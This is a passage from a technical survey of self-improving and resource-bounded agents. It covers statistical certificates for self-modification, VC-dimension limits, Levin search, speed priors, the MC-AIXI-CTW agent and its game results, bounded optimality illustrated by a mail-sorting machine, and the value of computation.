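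The Darwin Gödel Machine uses fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents also modify the procedure by which they propose and apply improvements, and extends the method beyond coding. Scores have since risen a great deal. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system by Liu and colleagues that reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. That system used a newer language model, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the gain came from a better search.

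### A budget for mistakes

The Darwin Gödel Machine does not guarantee that a change with a higher score is an improvement. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide a guarantee that is weaker than a proof but much easier to obtain. They define a system's utility as its average score on examples drawn from a fixed source. To replace the current system, a candidate must pass a statistical test on fresh examples, called a certificate. The test has a known limit on how often it passes a candidate that is no better than the current system.

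One such test is not enough for a system that keeps changing. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, an agent that independently tests 40 useless changes has an 87% chance of adopting at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total error budget δ and divide it among the tests. The kth test may, for example, have an error rate of

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 0.05, the first three rates are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and the infinite series adds to 0.05. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, so the agent has at most a 5% chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement. This holds even when earlier results influence later proposals, provided each test is valid for the candidate it examines. The agent must fix the candidate and set aside its share of the budget before seeing the test data, and a failed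 test uses up its share too.

Later tests need more examples to maintain the guarantee. For one simple test that Wu and colleagues analyse, about 2,400 examples are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a candidate that is 10 percentage points better, at the first test's error rate. At the tenth test's error rate, it takes about 3,700. An improvement of one point needs 100 times as many examples in each case. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of the fresh evidence in any one test has a fixed limit, the agent will almost certainly make only finitely many changes.

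Their experiments give the method mixed support. In one, Wu and colleagues ran an agent 2,000 times, and in each run it adjusted the settings of a numerical integration program over 40 rounds. When the agent adopted every change that did better on eight examples, 76.5% of the runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, no run did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the agent needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each change, with no overall budget, also made no errors and needed fewer evaluations. In four simulated settings, the budget cut the share of runs with an error from between 3% and 4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the agents ended with lower utility because they also rejected more of the useful changes.

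Wu and colleagues also ran two rounds on an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.9 points on 25,000 test draws, and the system adopted it. The second had gained 0.4 points on the data used to select it, but on fresh draws it was right where its parent was wrong 401 times and wrong where its parent was right 405 times, so the system rejected it. This shows that the procedure works on a real learning system, but two rounds are too few to measure how often it makes mistakes over a long run. The current version of the paper no longer counts some earlier results, on other images and a simulated lunar lander, as certified.

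### When gains on test data stop being reliable

An agent that can keep enlarging the set of rules it might learn may also fit its examples without learning to predict new ones. Suppose it has 20 examples, each a different number labelled "yes" or "no", and classifies numbers by whether a polynomial is positive. If it can use powers up to the 19th, some polynomial will fit the examples however they are labelled. If the labels came from coin tosses, the agent could get all 20 right and still be wrong about half the time on new examples.

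*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes an agent that uses polynomials and may add another power whenever this raises its measured utility. Each step looks justified, but without a limit on the powers, no amount of data is enough to guarantee good results. Wang and colleagues measure the capacity of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Polynomials with powers up to d have a VC dimension of d + 1. The paper proves that an agent can be sure of learning a nearly optimal rule from enough data, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version of the agent separately isn't enough, because a set containing one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but infinitely many such sets can together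 contain a rule for every labelling.

In this model, the agent makes a change only after proving that the change raises its utility on the evidence it has. The proofs are correct, but they cover only past data, so the change may not raise future utility. A Gödel machine avoids this problem if its utility function refers to future reward and its axioms correctly describe how the past bears on the future.

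Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new rules must belong to a set that is fixed in advance and has a VC dimension of at most K. The error on n separate validation examples must also fall by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a chosen margin and ε is of the order of √((K + ln(1/δ))/n). With high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, even if the agent uses the same validation examples many times. If K is 20, δ is 0.05 and the unspecified constant is 1, then ε is about 0.05 with 10,000 examples, so the measured error must fall by about 10 percentage points plus τ. With 50 examples, ε is 0.68, and no change could pass because the error would have to fall by more than 100 percentage points.

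These requirements are severe because they cover the worst possible source of data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such bounds suggest. Unlimited capacity therefore removes the guarantee, but measured gains may still be real.

### What proofs and tests can each guarantee

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example of a wrong rule that passes every test a learner tries. The learner has to find a rule that answers 0 or 1 for every whole number. The true rule looks at the last two binary digits and answers 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. The rule "give the third digit from the right" fits all three answers but wrongly answers 0 for the number 1.

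If the learner knows that the answer depends only on whether the number of 1s among certain of the last three binary digits is odd or even, the answers for 3 and 5 let it prove the answer for 6 without asking. Asking about 1 instead gives it enough information to prove the answer for every whole number. No finite number of tests could establish this without proof. But the learner needs to know what kind of rule it is looking for, and Lu proves that no general procedure can determine the kind of rule from the code of arbitrary programs.

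Certainty can also be unnecessary. In simulations with 600 tasks in which some kinds of input were very rare, learners that continued until random examples fully determined the rule finished in only 5% of cases. Learners that required only statistical assurance of at most 2% error finished in 91%, with an average error of about 0.3%. Learners that asked well-chosen questions finished every time, using 8 to 16 questions.

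Proofs have another advantage when the agent changes the procedure that judges changes, as a Gödel machine does when it replaces its proof searcher. The statistical designs need a part that the agent cannot change, because their guarantees fail if it can alter the test, the data or the budget record. Wang and colleagues note that a guard for this part would itself need guarding, and do not claim to have solved this problem.

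Tests can show that a change works even when nobody knows why, and they can expose a false belief about the world that a valid proof would carry into its conclusion. A Gödel machine can also use test results, because its observations become theorems, but it needs axioms that connect them to future reward. The Statistical Gödel Machine must likewise assume that its test examples come from the source that defines its utility. But Wu and colleagues proved the theorem about its error budget once, in advance. When the system runs, it counts right and wrong answers and compares a probability with a threshold, so a bounded agent can have a guarantee about its own changes without searching for proofs.

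## Bounded agents that work without proofs

An agent can use statistical tests instead of proofs to judge changes to itself. Other designs for bounded agents also prove nothing while they run. The oldest, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, solves problems whose answers are easy to check.

### Trying programs and checking their answers

Levin search shares computing time among all programs and gives the shortest ones the most. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes it as a simple loop:

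1. Set a time budget T to 1 step.
2. Give each program q a share P(q) of the budget, for example 2^−ℓ if it has ℓ bits. Run it within that share, which must also cover the time needed to check its output.
3. If no output passes the check, double T and start again.

The Gödel machine's proof searcher divides its time in much the same way, but Levin search looks directly for an answer. It never has to find out whether a program would halt, because it stops any program that exceeds its share of the time. If the task is to factor 8,633, it doesn't have to prove the successful program correct either, because multiplying 89 by 97 confirms the answer for this number.

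The slowdown depends on the length of the program, not on the number being factored. So if a fast factoring program exists, Levin search is as fast apart from a constant factor, but that factor doubles with every extra bit in the program. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, Levin search could reach programs two bits longer each year, and would need 40 years to get from 20 bits to 100.

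Without an easy way to check answers, the search could not identify a correct one. If the question were only whether 8,633 is prime, some very short programs would print "yes" and others "no", and choosing between them would require settling the question itself. Finding the best move in a chess position raises the same difficulty. Hutter's fast algorithm for well-defined problems covers such cases by relying on proofs that a program is always right, so it doesn't need to check each answer.

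Levin search also starts afresh with every problem. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, stores the programs that solved earlier problems, so that new programs can call them or edit copies of them. On an ordinary personal computer, it took about 0.3 days to learn to print any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. Within a few more days, it reused parts of that solution to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. It solved every version up to 30 disks, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves. The program it found works for any number of disks, but OOPS cannot prove this because it only tests programs. When it faces an endless series of tasks, it may therefore spend up to half its time looking for a replacement it doesn't need.

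An agent also has to predict, which search alone does not do. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right one 2^n. The left box is better in each of the first nine trials, so a search for the policy that did best so far returns "open the left box". But in the tenth trial, the left box holds 1,000 francs and the right one 1,024. To switch in time, the agent needs hypotheses about how the amounts will change.

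### Penalising slow hypotheses

Solomonoff's prior supplies such hypotheses but doesn't account for how long they take to run. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed a prior under which the data that no program can compute within t steps have a total probability of at most a constant divided by t.

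*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) analyses this prior and introduces a variant. In the variant, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to print the data has a weight of 2^−ℓ/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit. In Schmidhuber's version the weight is roughly 2^−2ℓ/t, which penalises length more heavily. Suppose a 50-bit program needs 2^n steps to print the first n digits of a sequence, and a 200-bit program needs n². Under the variant, the short program has more weight for the first 164 digits, and the fast one has more from then on.

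The penalty makes the prior computable. Very slow programs together can add only a little to it, so a predictor can stop running them and still bound the resulting error. It doesn't need to determine whether they would ever have printed anything, which is the question that makes AIXI uncomputable.

Filan and colleagues proved different results for different versions and sequences. In the table, n is the length of the sequence, and a program is "fast" if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

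| | Schmidhuber's prior | The variant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a sequence that a fast program prints | of the order log n | of the order log n |
| Extra loss on a random sequence whose probabilities a fast program can estimate | no useful bound known | at most of the order √(n log n) |
| Computing time, worst case | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Computing time on a sequence that a fast program prints | a fixed power of n | exponential |

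A predictor that uses Solomonoff's prior makes only finitely many errors on any computable sequence. With a speed prior, the bound on errors rises by only a fixed amount each time the sequence doubles in length. The version of the speed prior with the better guarantee for random sequences takes far longer to compute.

Neither prior is fast on every sequence, for a reason that also applies to other predictors. Suppose a fast program could predict every sequence that a fast program can print, with only about log n errors. Another program could run this predictor and always print the opposite of its prediction. That program would also be fast, but the predictor would be wrong about its output every time, which contradicts the assumption. A predictor that learns all fast sequences must therefore be slow on some of them, and an agent with a firm time limit can learn only a narrower set.

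An agent that adopts a speed prior to save time also assumes that its environment is quick to compute, which may be false. Schmidhuber inferred from his speed prior that the universe will probably not get many times older than it is now, since a longer history takes longer to compute.

Schmidhuber suggested replacing Solomonoff's prior in AIXI with the speed prior. In *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning*, Di Franco (2010) proposed a related agent whose hypotheses are neural networks running in step with the environment. A network that cannot produce its prediction in time gets no credit for that prediction. Di Franco relied on random sampling "rather than proofs" and reported no experimental results.

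### The first working approximation of AIXI

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built an agent that learned several small games on an ordinary workstation. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search and its mixture of all programs with context-tree weighting.

Context-tree weighting predicts a sequence one bit at a time from the bits just before it. Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies how far back to look. One tree might say that after a 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1. After a 0, the tree looks one bit further back and gives a probability of 0.3 if that bit was 1 and 0.5 if it was 0. The agent learns these numbers by counting. If a context has been followed by a zeros and b ones, the estimated probability of another 1 is

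(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

The method averages over all trees up to a chosen depth, with more weight on smaller trees. There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, and 458,330 of depth at most 5. Going through them one by one would soon become impossible, but they share most of their parts. Each node stores a weighted probability P_w for the bits seen in its context, calculated from its own counts and from its two branches:

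P_w = ½ · (probability from this node's counts) + ½ · P_w(branch 0) · P_w(branch 1)

The first half covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that look further back. Nodes at the maximum depth use only the counts. With a maximum depth of 5, a new bit changes six nodes, and the result is exactly the Bayesian average over all 458,330 trees.

At depth 1, the sequence 01010 has four bits to predict, because the first bit serves only as context. A tree that ignores context assigns these two 1s and two 0s a probability of 3/128. A tree that uses the previous bit assigns them a probability of (3/8)², or 18/128, because a 1 follows each 0 and a 0 follows each 1. The two trees started with equal weight, so the second now has 6/7 of the total. It assigns a probability of 5/6 to the next bit being 1, the first tree assigns 1/2, and the weighted average is 11/14, or about 0.79.

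To use this method in an agent, Veness and colleagues encode actions, observations and rewards as bits. The agent predicts the observation and reward bits, using a separate tree for each bit, and treats its actions only as context.

The agent plans by using its predictor to simulate possible futures. It stores the early part of these futures in a search tree and chooses actions at random beyond the tree. Within the tree, it scores each action by its average reward in earlier simulations plus a bonus that is larger for actions tried less often, and it favours actions with high scores. The bonus is proportional to √(ln T / Tₐ), where T is the number of visits to the situation and Tₐ the number of times the agent tried the action there. After 100 visits, an action tried 90 times gets a bonus of 0.23 and one tried 10 times gets 0.68, if the constant of proportionality is 1. As the number of simulations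 grows, the estimates converge to what exhaustive planning would give under the same predictor. The agent can stop at any moment and take the action that looks best so far.

AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to increase its total reward over its lifetime. MC-AIXI-CTW cannot plan that far ahead, so it also takes random actions while learning, but less often over time.

### What it learned to play

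The agent did not know the rules of the games in advance. In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for finding the gold and −1 for each time the agent listens. Listening indicates the door with the gold 85% of the time. After one report, opening the indicated door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two reports that agree, the probability of gold behind that door is 0.97, and the expected reward of opening it is about 6.7. The agent has to discover from experience that listening more than once brings a higher expected reward than listening once. In Extended Tiger, it must also listen while sitting and then stand up before opening a door.

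The table shows how much experience and search the agent needed for near-optimal play. The last column is for a simpler planner with the same predictor and number of simulations. This planner tries each possible first action many times, chooses later actions at random, and builds no search tree.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward | Simpler planner |
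|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
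| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In every game, the agent did at least as well as two earlier general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. The simpler planner did about as well as tree search in most games, so these results are better evidence for the predictor than for the planner. Extended Tiger is the clear exception, because its plans have several steps that must come in the right order.

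Veness and colleagues also tried a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. After some 250,000 cycles, it had learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable. Its scores were still improving with more experience and more search.

### What context trees cannot express

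The agent has a guarantee for environments with a fixed rule under which what happens next depends only on the last few cycles and the current action. If its trees are deep enough, the total squared error of its predicted probabilities after n cycles is at most of order log n. If the environment also has no permanent mistakes, the agent's long-run average reward should approach the best possible as its planning improves and its lifetime grows. Veness and colleagues say their argument for this second result is not completely rigorous.

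Each cycle of Pacman takes 26 bits, and the trees covered only about the last 96, so the agent could not use anything from more than four cycles earlier. Veness and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect such an agent to handle real images or sound.

Longer memory would not remove every limit. Suppose an examiner shows the agent numbers of 14 binary digits and rewards it for saying correctly whether each is prime. One branch of its tree can cover all the even numbers, since they end in 0. But the odd primes follow no simple pattern in their digits, so the tree needs very many branches, and the agent cannot answer reliably about 8,633 until it has seen that number. AIXI would come to rely on a short program that divides by successive primes. Hutter's suggestion that logical reasoning could emerge inside AIXI depended on hypotheses like this program. MC-AIXI-CTW has no hypotheses in which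 deduction could emerge, and it does not use deduction to choose its actions.

### Predicting rewards without a model of the environment

Even with a good predictor, MC-AIXI-CTW needed 25,000 simulated futures for each decision in Tiger. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that doesn't simulate futures. AIQI predicts the return of each available action, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. It usually takes the action with the highest expected return, but occasionally acts at random.

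The agent learns from the returns of past actions, but it finds out each return only many steps after the action. AIQI therefore rotates among N predictors, where N is at least H, the number of steps a return covers. Each predictor learns from the return of every Nth action, so the rewards it needs have arrived by its next turn.

Kim and Lee prove that, for any margin ε, AIQI has settings with which the value of its behaviour eventually stays within ε of the best possible. AIXI lacks this property for margins below 1/4, as does every agent that never acts at random. The settings can be demanding. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before and ε is 0.1, the theorem applies only with at least 104 predictors and an agent that acts at random at most once in a thousand steps. The theorem also gives no limit on how long the agent takes to reach this level.

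Its main condition is that each predictor's hypotheses include the true probabilities of the agent's own returns. These probabilities depend on how the agent will behave, which in turn depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee meet the condition for a very broad class of environments by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device for agents that reason about themselves. The general result therefore does not describe a program anyone could run.

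Lacking a model also limits what AIQI can learn from a record of someone else's actions. It learns what those actions were worth when that person also chose all the later ones, which can mislead it about what it could achieve itself. AIXI can use the same record to learn how the environment works and then plan its own actions. Kim and Lee prove that in some environments AIXI would learn to act optimally from such a record but AIQI would not.

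*From AGI to ASI*, co-authored by Hutter, treats universal AI as the well-understood theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. It discusses four paths beyond human level: larger systems, new paradigms, collectives of many agents and recursive improvement. Universal AI is a theoretical limit to aim for, not one of these paths.

### Logic as a language for hypotheses

An agent can escape some limits of context trees without proving anything. Veness and colleagues point out that the trees can branch on any yes-or-no questions about the agent's history (what logicians call predicates) instead of on recent bits, and the same efficient averaging still works.

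For the examiner's numbers, the questions could be whether the number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes up to 127. A tree that goes through these 31 questions in order and stops at the first "yes" has only 32 endings and classifies every 14-digit binary number correctly. The agent would then learn from other numbers what to say about 8,633. But someone has to supply the questions, and whoever chose these already knew that divisibility matters. With the wrong questions, the agent would do no better than before.

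A logical language lets a program build complex questions out of simpler ones. In 2022, Kee Siong Ng and co-authors used such a language to define state abstractions for an approximation of AIXI. A state abstraction treats two histories as the same situation if they agree on a chosen set of features. Their agent expresses the features in higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as over individual objects. It then selects a useful subset and applies a form of context-tree weighting to the resulting states. They tested the agent on controlling simulated epidemics in large contact networks. A feature like "more than a tenth of this person's contacts are infected" covers people with any number of contacts, whereas a list of recent bits would need a separate entry for each arrangement. The agent computes the values of these features from its history without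 searching for proofs.

Poole gives a more general argument for combining logic with decision theory. Decision theory doesn't specify how to represent the world. Bayesian networks are compact, but they are propositional, so they cannot express one rule for all the objects of some kind. Predicate logic can, but it can express uncertainty only with "or" and "some".

In Poole's independent choice logic, all the uncertainty comes from independent random choices, and logical rules determine what follows from each combination of choices. One of Poole's examples is an overhead projector. Its lamp lights up if the projector has power and both the lamp and the projector are in working order. If the projector has power, a faulty lamp may also happen to light up.

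Suppose the probability of power is 0.9, of a good lamp 0.95, of a projector in order 0.98, and of a faulty lamp working anyway 0.1. There are then two explanations for a lit lamp:

- power, a good lamp and a projector in order: 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.8379
- power and a faulty lamp that works anyway: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0045

The probability that the lamp lights up is their sum, 0.8424. If someone sees the lamp lit, the probability that it is faulty is 0.0045/0.8424, or about 0.5%. If a variable replaces the particular projector, the same two rules cover every projector in a university.

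This system uses logic to reason as well as to describe the world, because finding an explanation means deriving the observation from the rules and a set of choices. The number of explanations can grow very quickly, but a bounded agent doesn't need to find them all. An agent that has found only the first one here knows that the probability of a lit lamp is at least 0.8379. Poole's argument gives a designer a reason to use both logic and probability when the world contains many similar objects. It doesn't show that an agent in a simpler world needs logic, and MC-AIXI-CTW did well in its small games without it.

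### Where the speed comes from

AIXItl could never finish its proof search in practice, while MC-AIXI-CTW takes 0.1 to 13 seconds per decision in the eight small games. Leaving out the proofs explains only part of this difference. Hutter's time-limited mixture of environments also needs no proofs but is still far too slow, because it runs its programs separately. Context-tree weighting is fast because its hypotheses share so much structure that one short calculation covers them all. Willems and colleagues, who invented the method, proved this in the 1990s, so the agent doesn't need to prove anything itself.

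The guarantee, however, covers a much smaller set of environments, so an agent whose hypotheses are about the last 96 bits does not refute Schmidhuber's claim that the best general methods need proof search. AIXItl could in principle use a proof that a slow program for the digits of π and a fast one always agree. Levin search could find the fast program too, but no finite number of checks would establish that the two always agree. An agent without proofs can use such a shortcut only if its designer has proved it correct beforehand, or if the agent relies on the digits having matched so far.

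## A mail-sorting machine: the best program for limited hardware

Hutter, Schmidhuber and Veness each began with a decision-making method and then worked out how well it would do. One can also begin with the hardware and the environments it will face, and look for the best program that hardware can run. On this view, we should call a program on a particular machine rational, rather than a single decision.

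### From satisficing to the best program

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option he likes best. Simon suggested that people "satisfice" instead. They decide how good an option has to be, look at options one at a time, and take the first that is good enough. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives the example of someone who wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. Taking the first room that qualifies keeps the search short, but the person will reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and may then book a barely adequate one for $149.

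Satisficing doesn't specify how high the standard should be or how long to search. In 1971 I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which ignores the time and effort of thinking, from type II, which is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II chess player stops analysing a move when the likely improvement is no longer worth the time on the clock.

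Eric Horvitz moved the question from single decisions to whole systems. He introduced the term "bounded optimality" in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987). In a later note, *Bounded optimality*, he explains that the goal is to maximise a system's expected utility, given its hardware, over the whole series of problems it will meet. He contrasts this with Simon's approach, which he calls heuristic.

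### Four kinds of rationality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, made the idea precise by separating four notions:

- Perfect rationality: at every moment, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. Because computing takes time, no real agent can do this except in trivial environments.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually produces the action that was best when it began to think. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end qualifies, although it may take 10^50 times too long.
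- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent finds the best combination of computations and action, counting the time the computations take. This is how Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II.
- Bounded optimality: the agent runs the program that does best on its hardware in its environments.

Metalevel rationality sounds like the right standard for a limited agent, but choosing the best series of computations takes computation too, and is often harder than the original decision. Bounded optimality avoids this difficulty because it sets a standard for programs:

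l_opt = arg max(l ∈ L_M) Σ(E) p(E) · U(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L_M is the finite set of programs it can run, p(E) is the probability of environment E, and U(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens when M runs program l in E. Unlike AIXI's formula, which maximizes over actions, this one maximizes over programs. It needs no separate term for time spent thinking, because U already includes the effects of that time. For example, if a chess program runs out of time while looking for the perfect move, it loses the game, and the loss is counted in U.

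A finite set of programs always contains a best one, so every such machine has a program that meets the standard. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs. At least one of them has the best expected result in tournament chess, but nobody could search them all to find it.

### Sorting letters before the next one arrives

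Russell and Subramanian therefore turned to a simpler task. A machine reads the postcode on each letter and must sort it into a bin before the next one arrives. It runs one or more classifiers in a fixed order. When the next letter arrives, it acts on the answer from the most accurate classifier that has finished.

Suppose a quick classifier takes 1 second and is right 70% of the time, while a slow one takes 3 seconds and is right 95% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or none scores 0.

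| Program | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Quick alone | 0.9 × 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Slow alone | 0.7 × 0.95 | 0.665 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Slow, then quick | 0.7 × 0.95 | 0.665 |

If the quick classifier runs first, the slow one finishes after 4 seconds. The machine uses the quick answer if the next letter arrives between 1 and 4 seconds, which happens 30% of the time, and the slow answer if it arrives later, which happens 60% of the time. Running both delays the slow classifier by a second but gives the machine a fallback answer.

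With a known deadline, the fallback is useless. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program then runs only the most accurate classifier that can finish in time. If the next letter always arrives after 3.5 seconds, the machine should run only the slow classifier, because running the quick one first would leave too little time. One classifier is also enough if there is no deadline but each second lowers the result's value by a fixed amount. The quick one is better when that amount is more than 0.125.

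When the deadline is uncertain, the number of possible programs grows quickly with the number of classifiers. Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal program runs its classifiers in order of increasing accuracy. With 40 classifiers, this still leaves 2^40 possible programs, or about a trillion. Their algorithm builds the best sequence from shorter ones, and for uniformly distributed deadlines its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of classifiers.

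Russell and Subramanian tested this in a simulation with 40 neural networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds each. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. They also showed that the resulting program loses at most 0.03 even if each learned classifier is up to 0.01 worse than the best of its speed and the designer's estimates of the classifiers' accuracy are off by up to 0.01.

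Here, "optimal" means best among sequences of classifiers. A program that first checked the handwriting and skipped the quick classifier when it was messy might do better, but this machine cannot run it.

### A program for any deadline

Exact bounded optimality is fragile, because a slightly faster processor may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore ignore constant factors in speed, as computer scientists usually do when they compare algorithms. They call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some fixed number k and in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine k times as fast does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. They show that the usual notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case.

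The looser standard allows one program to serve for many kinds of deadline. The program runs whatever is best for a deadline of half a second, then for 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. With the two classifiers above, it does nothing in the first stage, runs the quick classifier in the next two, and runs the slow one after that. On the original machine, it has the quick classifier's answer after 1 second and the slow classifier's after 5. If the next letter arrives at a random time between 0 and 10 seconds, the program scores 0.755, compared with 0.78 for the best program.

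If the deadline is always exactly 3 seconds, the universal program has only the quick answer by then and scores 0.70, while the slow classifier alone would score 0.95. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has the slow answer after 1.25 seconds. Four times the speed is always enough, because for a deadline of t seconds, the first stage designed for at least t seconds is designed for less than 2t, and all the stages up to and including that one take less than 4t in total. A factor of four is far smaller than the constants in Hutter's fast algorithm, but that algorithm also has to find the programs it runs, whereas here the designer supplies them.

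The program also needs a rule for when to stop. The mail sorter stops when the next letter arrives. If an answer steadily loses value with delay and no signal marks the deadline, the designer has to specify how good an answer must be before the program stops, just as Simon's satisficer needs a standard.

### What a computation is worth

The mail sorter follows a fixed order, but other agents choose their computations as they go. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats this choice as a decision problem in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations. Following earlier work by Russell and Eric Wefald, it defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved.

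Suppose that action A has a utility of 10 and action B has a utility of either 16 or 0, with equal probability. Without computing further, the agent takes A, because B's expected utility is only 8. A computation that reveals B's utility lets the agent take B when it is 16 and A otherwise, for an average of 13. If running the computation reduces utility by 1, its net value is 13 − 10 − 1 = 2. If B's utility could never exceed 9, the agent would take A whatever it learned, so the computation would be a waste.

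Looking only one computation ahead can be misleading. Suppose B is worth 16 if exactly one of two intermediate results is positive, and 0 otherwise. Each result is independently positive with probability 1/2, and computing it subtracts 0.5 from the total value. Knowing one result leaves B's chances at one half, so computing it alone can't change the decision and seems worthless. But computing both has a net value of 2. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) therefore separates a computation's immediate value from the value of the later computations it makes possible.

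The same reasoning applies to testing whether 8,633 is prime. For numbers between 7,921 and 9,408, the last prime to try is 89, and it divides about 2.4% of those with no smaller prime factor. An agent that has tried the 23 primes below 89 without finding a factor therefore has a chance of about 0.024 of finding one with the last division. Suppose the agent is about to pay 0.90 for a ticket worth 1 if the number is prime. Finding a factor would save the 0.90, so the last division is worth about 0.02. If the division costs 0.05, the agent should skip it, even though 8,633 is divisible by 89.

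The standard theory cannot explain this choice. An exercise in *Bounded Rationality* concerns an agent that can turn left, turn right, or sit down to compute which way is better. If computing takes any effort, turning either left or right generally has a higher expected utility than sitting down. An ideal agent has no reason to compute, because its choices already reflect everything the computation could show. Computing can be worth the effort only for an agent that is uncertain about the result, and that result is a logical or mathematical fact.

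### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. An agent might ask whether working it out is worthwhile, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on forever. Economists and philosophers call this the regress problem. It is a difficulty for any theory that explains imperfect choices by assuming the agent uses the best possible method of choosing, because finding the best method may be harder than finding the best action.

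Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tried to show that the regress doesn't harm the theory. Suppose one action pays $100, while another pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can pick an action immediately, or first try to find out whether the number is prime. It may not know how hard that will be, so it can also look for a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language. Each way of reducing its uncertainty is another option with its own uncertainty.

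Lipman asks whether some set of options is complete, meaning that it includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options in the set. Combining all the finite levels of deliberation does not generally produce a complete set. A procedure could use a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end, and it would belong to none of those levels. But Lipman proves that continuing the construction beyond the finite levels, using the infinite ordinal numbers, eventually produces a complete set. The agent then chooses whichever option in that set looks best to it.

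The theorist builds the levels, so the agent does not have to think through infinitely many of them. The result removes the charge of inconsistency, but it takes the agent's view of its options as given and proves only that a complete set exists. A designer cannot learn from it what the set contains or how to build an agent that chooses well from it. Thorstad adds that the higher levels look less and less like problems that a limited agent faces, because each takes more effort to think about and brings less benefit. He would assess each level separately. It may be best to do nothing about the twelfth level of deliberation, and one can conclude this without first solving the levels above it.

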